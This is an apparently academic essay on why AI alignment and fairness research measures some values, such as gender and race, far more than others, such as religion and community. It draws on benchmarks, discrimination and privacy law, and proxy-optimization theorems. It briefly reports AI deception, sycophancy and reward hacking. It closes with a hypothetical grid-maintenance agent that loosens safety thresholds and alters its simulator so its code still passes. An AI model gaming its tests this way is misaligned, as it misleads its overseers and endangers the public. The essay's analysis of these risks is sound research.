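An early choice of values has spread in much the same way in alignment research. Anthropic's 2021 paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A year later Anthropic publicly released preference data. Collecting new preferences means hiring people to compare thousands of answers, and Smart and colleagues found several papers that describe human raters as too expensive or too slow.

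Smart and colleagues write of the "dominance" of Anthropic's scheme, citing five papers that used the dataset and five others that adopted the three values as a guide. These ten examples show that people reuse the scheme, but they aren't a full count, so they can't show how much of alignment research does. The sample also favors the scheme because two of the four seed papers are Anthropic's own.

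The reuse also narrowed the list of values, because the public dataset has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness but none for honesty. A rater may still prefer an honest answer, but a researcher who wants to train specifically for honesty needs other data. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also leave no obvious place for piety or community. A developer could count respect for a religious fast as part of helpfulness, but only if someone thinks to include it.

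Even critics depend on this dataset. Obi and colleagues chose it to find out which values preference data contain, partly because an audit is most useful when it examines widely used data. But their study also increased the number of papers that use the dataset.

### BBQ as a template

BBQ has a similar position in tests of chatbot bias. It supplied nearly all the bias questions in Prandi and colleagues' sample of benchmarks that developers used. Companies have a good reason to keep reporting BBQ scores, because readers can then compare new models with older ones. But the scores cover only the groups that BBQ's creators chose, largely from a US legal list.

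BBQ is easier to extend than Adult, however, because researchers can write new questions for it, whereas they can't add caste to data collected from people in 1994. Indian researchers wrote caste questions for BharatBBQ, and Vedula and colleagues then reused them with the group names removed. As an early benchmark, BBQ gave both groups a format, a scoring rule and an audience, which made caste, a neglected topic, easier to study.

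The extensions also keep BBQ's multiple-choice format, which works for measuring stereotypes. But the format can't show whether a chatbot gives a Dalit student worse career advice, because that advice has no single correct answer and the harm may appear only when someone compares many conversations.

### Values that are easy to score

A value can attract research because it is easy to measure, even if it had no early benchmark. Scores let researchers tell quickly whether a change helped, and they give a paper a clear result. Reuel and colleagues counted the most outside results on sensitive content and none on labor, which fits this explanation.

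Researchers sometimes replace the question they want to answer with one that is easier to score. LaCroix and Luccioni discuss attempts to test machines' ethics with moral dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The dilemma has only two options, so a machine's choices are easy to record and compare. But philosophers devised such cases to examine why an action might be permissible, not to provide correct answers for a test. A machine could give the popular answer to every trolley problem and still treat patients or job applicants badly.

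Comparing research on religious and gender bias helps separate the effect of easy measurement from that of an early start. BBQ scores its questions on both by the same rule, so testing for either takes the same effort, yet researchers write far more about gender. Ease of measurement therefore can't fully explain that gap, though it may explain why both kinds of bias get more attention than piety.

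A value may also be called hard to measure because nobody has tried to measure it. Suppose a user tells a health chatbot that she is fasting until sunset and asks how to cope with a headache. A rater could easily check whether the chatbot tells her to eat lunch and whether it mentions symptoms that would make fasting dangerous. A few hundred such conversations would make a usable test of respect for religious practice. Effects on community are harder to measure. To find out whether chatbots weaken a congregation or a neighborhood, researchers might have to follow people for years and compare them with similar people who used chatbots less.

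### When AI systems do the research

AI agents now do some alignment research, and scores are especially useful to them because an agent can test ideas repeatedly without waiting for a person. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

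Models have been much worse at judging research ideas. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave them 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, and this was the best result among several models, so even this small advantage over chance could be partly luck. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

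Together, these results suggest that automation will widen the gap between values that have a score and values that don't:

1. AI agents make fast progress on problems with a reliable score.
2. They are poor at judging research when no score is available.
3. AI agents will do a growing share of research.
4. So a growing share of research will go to values that have a score.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a field produces 50 papers a year on problems with a score and 50 on problems without one. Agents then increase output on the scored problems tenfold, to 500 papers, and output on the unscored problems by half, to 75. The unscored share falls from 50% to 13%, although the number of those papers has grown. Even if everyone who had worked on scored problems moved to unscored ones, while agents kept producing 500 papers a year on the scored problems, there would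 be 150 papers on unscored problems, or 23% of the total.

The second premise is the weakest. *TASTE* tested whether models can choose between research proposals, not whether agents can make progress on piety or community, and a proposal about a measurable problem can be hard to judge too. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues studied only measurable failures, so their results can't show how much worse the agents would do on other problems. Nobody has directly compared the two kinds of problem, and the widening gap is still a prediction.

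Agents could also narrow the gap by making new tests faster to write. They could draft hundreds of conversations about fasting in an afternoon, and Muslims who fast could then correct them and decide what a respectful answer looks like. Once that test existed, other agents could work on the problem as they did on sycophancy. But someone has to ask for the test first. The ten failures in the Anthropic study were "well-characterized", which means people had already spent years deciding that they mattered and working out how to recognize them.

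## How legal protected categories shape what is measured

Laws forbid discrimination based on certain listed characteristics, such as sex or religion, which are called protected categories. Someone testing an AI system for discrimination therefore rarely has to decide from scratch which groups matter. The law could steer attention both because researchers may copy the official lists into their benchmarks and because companies may test for the kinds of discrimination that could bring a lawsuit.

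Legal protection may explain which groups get any attention at all, but it does not easily explain why some get more than others. A single sentence of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by sex or by religion, yet researchers write about gender several times as often as about religion.

### From an official list to two benchmarks

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US federal laws against workplace discrimination. Its *Who is protected from employment discrimination?* lists race, color, religion, sex (including pregnancy, sexual orientation and transgender status), national origin, age (40 or older), disability and genetic information.

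Two well-known tests for language models started from this list. For *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), Nangia, Vania and colleagues paid American crowdworkers to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One pair describes people who live in trailer parks, then people who live in mansions, as alcoholics. A model with no preference would assign the stereotyping sentence a higher probability in half of the pairs. The other test, *BBQ* (2021), also takes most of its nine categories from the EEOC.

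| Characteristic | On the EEOC list | Pairs in CrowS-Pairs | Items in BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or color | Yes | 516 | 6,880 |
| Sex or gender | Yes | 262 | 5,672 |
| National origin | Yes | 159 | 3,080 |
| Religion | Yes | 105 | 1,200 |
| Age | Yes | 87 | 3,680 |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | 84 | 864 |
| Disability | Yes | 60 | 1,556 |
| Genetic information | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Socioeconomic status | No | 172 | 6,864 |
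| Physical appearance | No | 63 | 1,576 |

CrowS-Pairs and BBQ both start from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) list of protected categories, but they drop genetic information and add socioeconomic status and physical appearance. CrowS-Pairs calls its categories a "narrowed version" of the list, which is not quite accurate, since both teams also used their own judgment about what to add. Neither team added caste, which is also missing from the EEOC list.

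Being on the list also doesn't guarantee a category much coverage. Nangia and colleagues paid workers a $1 bonus for every four examples that covered four different categories, after finding in pilots that they couldn't cover all nine without it. Even with the bonus, a third of the examples are about race.

BBQ is even more lopsided. It has at least 25 question templates for each category, but the number of items made from them varies widely. According to the counts in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024), 27,120 items combine race with gender or socioeconomic status, in addition to the items about race alone. In total, 58% of BBQ's 58,492 items involve race and 2% involve religion. If a model's bias score on religion rose from 0 to 0.5, its average score over all items would rise by only about 0.01.

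Copying the list did at least produce early figures on religion. Nangia and colleagues tested three models, which preferred the stereotyping sentence in 71–75% of the pairs on religion and 57–65% of the pairs on gender. The religion figures rest on only 105 pairs, and much newer models did well on religion in Vedula and colleagues' tests. But in the figures available in 2020, religion looked like the bigger problem, and most researchers still went on studying gender.

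Later evaluations kept BBQ's American categories. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large collection of tests from Stanford, adopted BBQ unchanged and repeated its reference to the EEOC. Inspect Evals' *BBQ*, on a UK government code page, offers the same test ready to install and describes its categories as relevant to English-speaking contexts in the United States. British equality law also covers marriage and philosophical belief, so a British company that relies on this test will miss two characteristics on which it could face a claim.

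### The threat of a lawsuit

Discrimination law covers more than deliberate exclusion. *Prohibited Employment Policies/Practices*, an EEOC page reprinted by LibreTexts, explains that employers may not use neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group, unless the job requires them. American lawyers call this disparate impact. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that the EU equivalent is indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify by showing a legitimate aim and appropriate means.

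Suppose a hiring program gives extra points for an unbroken work history and so rejects more mothers. Nobody intended this, and it won't be discovered unless someone compares results for women and men. Disparate-impact law gives a company a reason to make that comparison, but also a reason to avoid it, since a plaintiff can demand to see the results.

Some laws settle the matter by requiring the count. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates

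impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law requires these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. It doesn't require them for religion, age or disability, although the city forbids discrimination based on all three. An employer can therefore comply without learning anything about how the tool treats Muslims. The specific duty to measure shapes testing here, and it covers much less than the ban on discrimination.

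Federal pressure on companies to measure disparate impact has weakened since 2025. In April of that year, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The EEOC then moved to close workers' complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the order didn't change that statute, so workers can still sue. States and cities can also still enforce their own rules. The change therefore weakens the incentive to measure much more for companies that mainly feared federal investigators than for those that feared private lawsuits.

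Any effect on testing is hard to see so far. In Reuel and colleagues' study, developers' release reports already covered bias in less detail in 2024, before the order. But these reports describe general-purpose models, and any effect would probably appear first among firms that sell hiring or lending software, which rarely publish their tests. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing the audits of hiring tools that some places require with what the same firms disclose elsewhere.

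### Eight legal instruments and 36 datasets

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) test the legal explanation most directly in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, which compares what the law protects with what researchers study. For the law, they used six human rights documents, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, and two bundles of laws, one on fair lending in the United States and one on fair hiring in the EU. For the research, they examined 36 tabular datasets and 142 papers that used them, a total of 280 paper-dataset combinations.

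The table shows how many of the eight instruments name each characteristic, counting equivalent terms such as "creed" for religion or "fortune" for property. The last column covers data protection, which is discussed below.

| Characteristic | Legal instruments (of 8) | Sensitive data under EU privacy law |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 8 | Yes |
| Sex or gender | 8 | No |
| Religion | 8 | Yes |
| Language | 6 | No |
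| Disability | 5 | Yes, as health data |
| Property or wealth | 5 | No |
| Age | 4 | No |
| Political opinion | 4 | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | 3 | Yes |

All eight legal instruments protect religion, but none of the 36 datasets records it. Three datasets have a column on disability or health, though no paper used these columns to test for unfair treatment. More datasets record wealth or social position, but researchers seldom treat either as a sensitive attribute.

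Only half of the eight instruments name age, yet Chen and colleagues found far more papers on age than on religion in their survey of fairness testing. Simson and colleagues also found papers that treated alcohol consumption, body-mass index or neighborhood as sensitive, though none of the instruments mentions them. The most likely reason is that the datasets used in those papers included these attributes.

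A human rights declaration doesn't let anybody sue a bank, so the eight instruments arguably shouldn't count equally. Differences in enforceable law still don't explain why age gets more attention than religion, because the two bundles of lending and hiring law both cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. But neither bundle covers wealth in general, although the American one protects people who receive public assistance. Weak legal protection may therefore be one reason why researchers treat poverty as an ordinary fact about a person.

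Simson and colleagues give two other reasons for the treatment of wealth. In many datasets, income or creditworthiness is what the model has to predict, which makes it awkward to demand equal predictions for rich and poor. Many people also see wealth as earned, and so regard unequal treatment as deserved.

One proposed explanation for the lack of attention to religion is that government data, such as census records, often leave it out. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American lenders to report details of mortgage applicants so that regulators can look for discrimination, but religion isn't one of those details. As with hiring tools in New York, a law that requires someone to record a characteristic seems to affect what gets measured more than a law that only protects it.

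Research on race might partly make up for this, because religion and ethnicity often overlap, but Simson and colleagues doubt that it does enough. US government statistics have traditionally classed people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white, so an audit by race could hide discrimination against many Muslims by counting them as white.

The study covers only tabular data, and the result would be different for language models, where researchers have documented bias against Muslims. The papers it reviews run only to 2021, though a check of papers from 2023 found much the same habits, apart from the quick adoption of Ding and colleagues' census data. Its sample builds on Fabris and colleagues' earlier survey, so it isn't independent evidence that a few old datasets dominate the field. The result still damages the legal explanation, because it shows that even nearly universal legal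 protection does not produce attention on its own.

### What happens to a protected category in practice

A protected characteristic can also lose much of its legal meaning when researchers prepare data for an experiment. The COMPAS data on American defendants has six categories for race. Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 papers handled these categories. One paper kept all six, 38 discarded some of the defendants, and 20 merged groups. Fifty-three of the papers ended up with only two groups, and no paper that changed the categories kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. Most of this research on race therefore can't reveal anything about discrimination against Native Americans.

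US employment law protects workers from the age of 40, but three papers using a popular dataset on a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing compared clients between about 25 and 60 with everyone else, which puts a 22-year-old and a 75-year-old in the same group. Nine papers used this dataset in seven different ways. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each version and ranked them by fairness. The rankings from different versions were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.04, while the rankings by predictive performance had a correlation of 0.75. Which model ranked as the fairest therefore depended on which paper's definition of the protected category was used.

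### Privacy law and the missing column

Discrimination law gives people a reason to record religion or disability, but data-protection law often stops them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organizations from using "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories cover race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, and genetic or biometric data that identifies a person. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act strictly limits what employers may ask about disability.

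The idea that privacy law shapes attention is consistent with how researchers treat several characteristics. They study sex and age heavily, which are not on the GDPR list, and give little study to religion, health and sexual orientation, which are. Race and wealth don't fit this pattern, because race is on the list and comes second only to gender in research, while wealth is not on the list and gets little attention. European privacy law also can't explain why the Adult and COMPAS datasets lack a column for religion, since they record Americans in 1994 and in 2013–14, and the GDPR took effect in 2018. Simson and colleagues also conclude that data protection is only part of the explanation.

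The EU has tried to resolve the conflict. Article 10(5) of its AI Act, from 2024, let companies that provide high-risk systems, such as hiring software, use special-category data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) put this exception in a new Article 4a and widened it to also cover organizations that use high-risk systems, and those that provide or use any other AI system or model. One example in the regulation is a tool that scores permit applications and could shut some groups out of public services. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

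The exception comes with strict conditions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out in full:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The organization limits reuse of the data and disguises people's identities.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It doesn't pass the data to anyone else.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
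- It records why it needed the data.

Europe's data-protection authorities had asked for tight limits of this kind in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported.

These conditions protect people whose religion or health could be used against them, but they also mean the exception will do little for research outside companies. A bank may now record applicants' religion to audit its lending model, but it may not give the records to a university and must delete them afterward. The exception therefore can't produce a public dataset that researchers could reuse in hundreds of later papers, as they did with Adult.

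The wider exception also does not require anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must check for it, but the same amendments postponed the rules for those systems. For now, European companies are freer to examine religious discrimination but have little more reason to do so. A separate proposal may loosen the rules on personal data further. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that EU member states agreed in October on a position that would make more personal data available for training AI. This would not by itself make audits easier, because permission to train on people's data does not provide a record of which groups they belong to.

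### Characteristics that nobody records

Some characteristics would be hard to study even without privacy law. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons why datasets leave out sexual orientation and gender identity. Survey designers may not have thought to ask about them. Asking may be illegal, or dangerous for those who answer, since some countries punish homosexuality. And there may be no fixed value to record, because people's understanding of their own sexuality or gender can change over time and differ between cultures.

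Researchers can't check whether a system fails a particular group if their data doesn't identify who belongs to it. Tomasev and colleagues describe a system that predicts who is likely to contract HIV, so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. In one test it identified 46.4% of future cases among men and none among women. The researchers could discover this because medical records include sex. If the system had also failed transgender patients, they could not have detected it from records without gender identity.

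Developers could try to infer the missing information, but that creates a new harm. In 2017 researchers trained a model on 35,326 photographs of faces to guess people's sexual orientation. Critics have found serious flaws in the study, but a more accurate tool would be more dangerous, because a hostile government could use it to find gay people. Even a hospital that guesses patients' orientation to check the quality of their care might expose someone who had told nobody.

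Another approach is to protect groups without knowing who is in them. A model's overall error rate already puts a limit on how badly it can treat a group:

highest possible error rate for a group = overall error rate ÷ group's share of the population.

A model with a low overall error rate can still have a high error rate for a small minority. If a model is wrong about 5% of people, its error rate can be at most 10% for a group that makes up half the population, but as high as 50% for a group that makes up a tenth of it. If a group makes up 5% or less, the model could be wrong about every member.

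Distributionally robust optimization, one of the methods that Tomasev and colleagues discuss, does not require data on sexual orientation. The developer chooses a minimum group size, and training is designed to reduce the worst average error that any group above that size could suffer, whoever its members are. But this works only if the answers treated as correct in the training data are fair. If past managers turned down gay applicants and the model learns to do the same, the method counts those rejections as correct.

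### Groups that no law lists

AI systems also sort people into groups that discrimination law does not name. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) calls these algorithmic groups. Some are easy to understand, such as dog owners, gamblers or video gamers. Others have no name because a program defines them by mouse movements, web traffic or the pixels in a picture. If a lender's model shows that video gamers repay less often, the lender could charge them more, and in most cases they would have no legal claim unless they could link gaming to a protected category such as sex.

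Wachter shows that the European Court of Justice has been reluctant to add protected grounds to the EU directives that companies mostly face, though a longer list is the obvious remedy. The Court refused to recognize chronic sickness as a new ground, and obesity qualifies only where it amounts to a disability. The list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights looks open, because the Charter forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, but the directives are narrower.

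The Court took the same approach to combinations of protected characteristics. In one case, a pension scheme paid a surviving partner only if the couple had formed their partnership before the member turned 60. The claimant turned 60 before the law let him enter a civil partnership with another man. The Court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation alone, and held that combining the two did not create a new category. On that reasoning, a hiring program that invites equal shares of men and women, and of Black and white applicants, might be lawful even if it rejects most Black women. Meding considers it an open question how far the Court recognizes discrimination on combined grounds.

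A longer list of protected categories would help in some cases. If the EEOC named caste, the next American team to copy its list would probably write questions about caste. But religion has been on nearly every list for decades and is still missing from the data tables that fairness researchers use, so listing a new category wouldn't be enough without data or a duty to measure it. No list could keep up with algorithmic groups, which may exist for a few hours and whose members usually don't know they belong.

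Lists of protected groups also protect values only indirectly. A health chatbot that urges every user to eat lunch treats everyone alike but burdens Muslims fasting during Ramadan. Within discrimination law, disparate-impact law comes closest to addressing this problem, because it covers the effects of neutral rules on people who live differently. The US retreat from disparate-impact law therefore matters for piety as well as for equal hiring.

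Wachter proposes asking whether people have any control over the criteria used to make decisions about them. A student who needs good grades for university knows what to aim for, but a loan applicant assessed on how she moves her mouse can't plan around that. The criterion might as well be a trait she was born with. Wachter calls this artificial immutability, and argues that decision criteria should be stable, transparent, backed by evidence and ethically acceptable.

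An auditor could test for arbitrary criteria without any list of groups by submitting each loan application twice, from different browsers or a week apart, and counting how often the decision changes. A bank that consistently rejected single parents would pass this test, so auditors would still have to compare groups.

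## The argument that omitted values are lost

If nobody tests how chatbots treat a religious fast, nobody finds out when they treat it badly. Some theorists fear something worse: that training an AI system hard on the values people measure will wear away the ones they don't. The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies train AI systems on a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for everything people value.
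2. The proxy leaves out neglected values.
3. Values compete for limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another.
4. So a system that optimizes the proxy strongly enough will drive the omitted values down.

Designers often leave values out by accident. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the example of a designer who thinks of fetching coffee as one task, although it also includes not hurting anyone in the break room. Designers also leave values out knowingly. It is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers.

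A value that researchers neglect may still influence training. Most alignment papers use people's preferences as a stand-in for their values, so a value that no benchmark covers can affect training if it changes which answers raters prefer. The second premise is most plausible for values that few raters hold, or that rarely come up when raters compare two answers.

The third premise comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, some easier to measure than others. Their opening example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the main version of the model, the cost of effort depends only on total effort across tasks, so a reward for one task always draws attention away from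 the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can then be the best contract, even when the employer can measure some of the work well.

A related idea is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This wording is too sweeping to be useful because it doesn't state when a proxy fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the mechanisms behind the law don't make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimization doesn't always make things worse.

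### A model of an incomplete objective

The best-known attempt to do this is *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020). In its model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. People's utility rises with every attribute, but so does the use of resources, and only states within the resource limit are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

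The agent receives a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. It gradually changes the world, staying within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose the process had settled while an omitted attribute, such as community well-being, was still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on it. The agent could then raise the proxy by using those resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. So the proxy was not yet at its maximum, and the process could not have settled there.

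The proof doesn't assume that the agent is hostile to community well-being. The result is also the same however much people care about the omitted attribute, since the proxy contains no information about that.

The theorem does not show that the final state is bad. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical critique of the model, gives an example in which the final state is ideal. Two attributes share five units of a resource, and people value one of them twice as much per unit as the other. An agent whose proxy includes only the more valuable attribute puts all five units into it and leaves the other at zero, which is also the best possible outcome for people.

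### Early gains and a later loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. People care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

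The paper gives no starting values, so suppose the site begins at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement quality. Suppose too that no attribute can fall below zero. The agent then raises the first two attributes equally while the other two fall equally:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility |
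|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Total utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.14. At the start, gaining a point on the proxy means losing only a seventh of a point of diversity and well-being, but by the time the site reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), it means losing seven points.

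Utility doesn't fall below its starting level until the proxy has risen about 99% of the way to its maximum. A company that compared the site with its original version at any earlier point would find that optimization had helped. Utility then falls by 1.86 points as the proxy gains its last 0.14 points.

Adding up the attributes also hides who loses. Diversity and well-being fall from the first step, while the total is still rising. Someone who visits the site mainly for its community is worse off throughout, even when total utility is highest.

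The result also depends on the starting point. If the site begins at (2, 2, 2, 2), it has resources to spare. The agent can raise revenue and engagement quality to 6.78 each without reducing diversity or well-being, which increases total utility from 8 to 17.56. After that, further gains in revenue and engagement quality require reducing the other two. Even if the agent reduces both to zero, total utility is 14.14, still well above 8. A technology that creates new resources can therefore leave people better off overall while eliminating something they value.

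### When the loss has no limit

With a floor of zero, the loss in the website example is modest. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold.

The first is called compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that reach it and stay within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded. Loosely, continuing to change the world in any one direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each further gain in an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses.

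The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. When both conditions hold, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually reduces utility to the chosen level or lower, whatever path the agent takes.

An example from Neth shows how this works. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. Utility is x + y, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

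The proxy includes only happiness. If beauty can't fall below 0, happiness and total utility both reach 4.25. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness reaches 4.32, but total utility drops to −95.68. The agent gives up 100 points of beauty for 0.07 points of happiness because any gain in happiness raises the proxy.

The website example can't show a loss of this kind, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case of the second theorem. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

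Neth has two objections to the compactness condition. It is too weak to show that a proxy will do harm, because real floors may not be low enough. In his example with a floor of zero, a world that starts at (2, 2) improves slightly, from a utility of 4 to 4.25. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible level, and proxies can clearly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

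He suggests replacing compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. Some omitted value must be above its floor today, and every possible world in which that value is at its floor must be worse than the present one. When this condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than they are now. The condition only requires comparing possible worlds with the present, not putting an exact number on utility.

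Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The website that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) doesn't meet it, because if well-being alone were zero, the other three attributes could add up to 17.32, which is more than 16. The agent still does harm there because it removes both well-being and diversity.

People can disagree about whether a value like piety meets the condition. Many believers would say that a world with no religious devotion would be worse than today's, whatever else improved, and some secular people would say it wouldn't. Whether the loss of an omitted value counts as a disaster therefore depends partly on moral questions that no theorem can settle.

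### Proxies that include every value

Neth also points out that a proxy can be simple without leaving anything out. If the true value of a situation is a weighted sum of happiness and beauty, and nobody knows the weights, a designer might just add the two together. The first theorem doesn't apply to such a proxy.

Even a crude way of including a value can protect it well. Suppose the website's proxy covers all four attributes but gives diversity and well-being only a third of the weight they deserve. The agent then ends at about (6.71, 6.71, 2.24, 2.24), with a total utility of 17.89, up from 16. The total would stay above 16 as long as the proxy gave diversity and well-being more than a seventh of the weight they deserve. This is a serious objection to the argument's second premise, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing and so may give some weight to piety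 or community even if no developer thought to include them.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, reply that including every attribute doesn't rule out very bad results. They studied proxies that rise with each attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. An agent optimizing such a proxy ends up at a state where it can't improve one attribute without reducing another. When the set of possible states is bounded, each of these end states, including the one people like least, results from some proxy of this kind. In the website example, that could be (10, 0, 0, 0), where revenue is 10 and every other attribute is 0. Its total utility is 10, lower than the 14.14 that resulted from leaving two attributes out.

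Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. It could still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate the food.

Cross and colleagues also studied proxies that are right about nearly every situation and wrong about a few. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction:

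| What the trains do | People's rating | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, so it would pass a test that tolerates errors on a quarter of them. It then causes the crash, because it rates that outcome highest. Cross and colleagues proved that if people consider no outcome perfect, only a test that allows no errors can exclude such an agent. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and one wrong rating would be enough to cause this failure. If people rate some outcomes as perfect, the test can tolerate more errors, because the agent must also be wrong about every perfect outcome.

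These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to find one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Estimating the danger would require knowing how often training produces each possible proxy, which their model doesn't cover. The railway test is also unrealistic because it counts a crash as just one outcome among four, when any engineer would check that outcome first. Developers can't do the same for a value they have overlooked, because they don't know which outcome to check.

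Some dangerous errors look much less contrived. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that slightly overvalues a stepping stone toward its goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000, but the agent must then spend about 100 steps in a state with no reward, so it averages about 10 per step. The stepping stone, which might be money, has no value in itself, but the proxy reward mistakenly gives it 50 per step. The agent gets more proxy reward by staying at the stepping stone forever. Designers could easily make this mistake, since people often confuse what is useful with what is good in itself. But the damage depends on the rewards and delays in the example, so a similar error elsewhere could be harmless.

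### Values that support each other

The third premise, that values compete, is the most doubtful. Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes further work on the other harder, and complements if it makes that work easier, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. If an omitted value complements something in the proxy, optimizing the proxy may protect that value.

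Suppose an agent running a website maximizes only engagement, but people won't engage with a community that has fallen apart. Engagement can't exceed twice the level of community well-being, and the squares of the two can add up to at most 100. The agent ends with engagement at 8.94 and well-being at 4.47. Without the first limit, well-being would fall to zero. Similarly, a company might find that respecting religious practice in its chatbot helps keep believers as customers.

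This kind of link protects an omitted value only to the extent that the value helps increase the proxy. In the example, people would prefer 7.07 of each, so well-being is still too low. Small groups get less protection because losing them as customers hardly affects a company's figures.

Many values don't compete much with each other. A chatbot answering a fasting user's question about a headache can take her fast into account by adding a sentence or two. Competition is more likely when developers with a limited staff have to choose which tests to build, or when one answer can't satisfy two users who want opposite things. Anyone making the argument therefore has to identify the resource that each value competes for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do this in their website example, where the resource is users' attention, which is clearly limited.

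### How strongly real systems optimize

The theorems apply to an agent that has pushed its proxy as high as possible, but real training stops much sooner. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, have been benign, and that developers can usually fix the objective afterward. They expect catastrophe only from very capable agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. An agent that acts at random would be too incompetent to do much damage.

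Their example is an agent that maintains the software for a power grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns. A very capable agent might therefore loosen the thresholds for those shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. Its measured performance would improve, but the risk of a huge blackout would grow.

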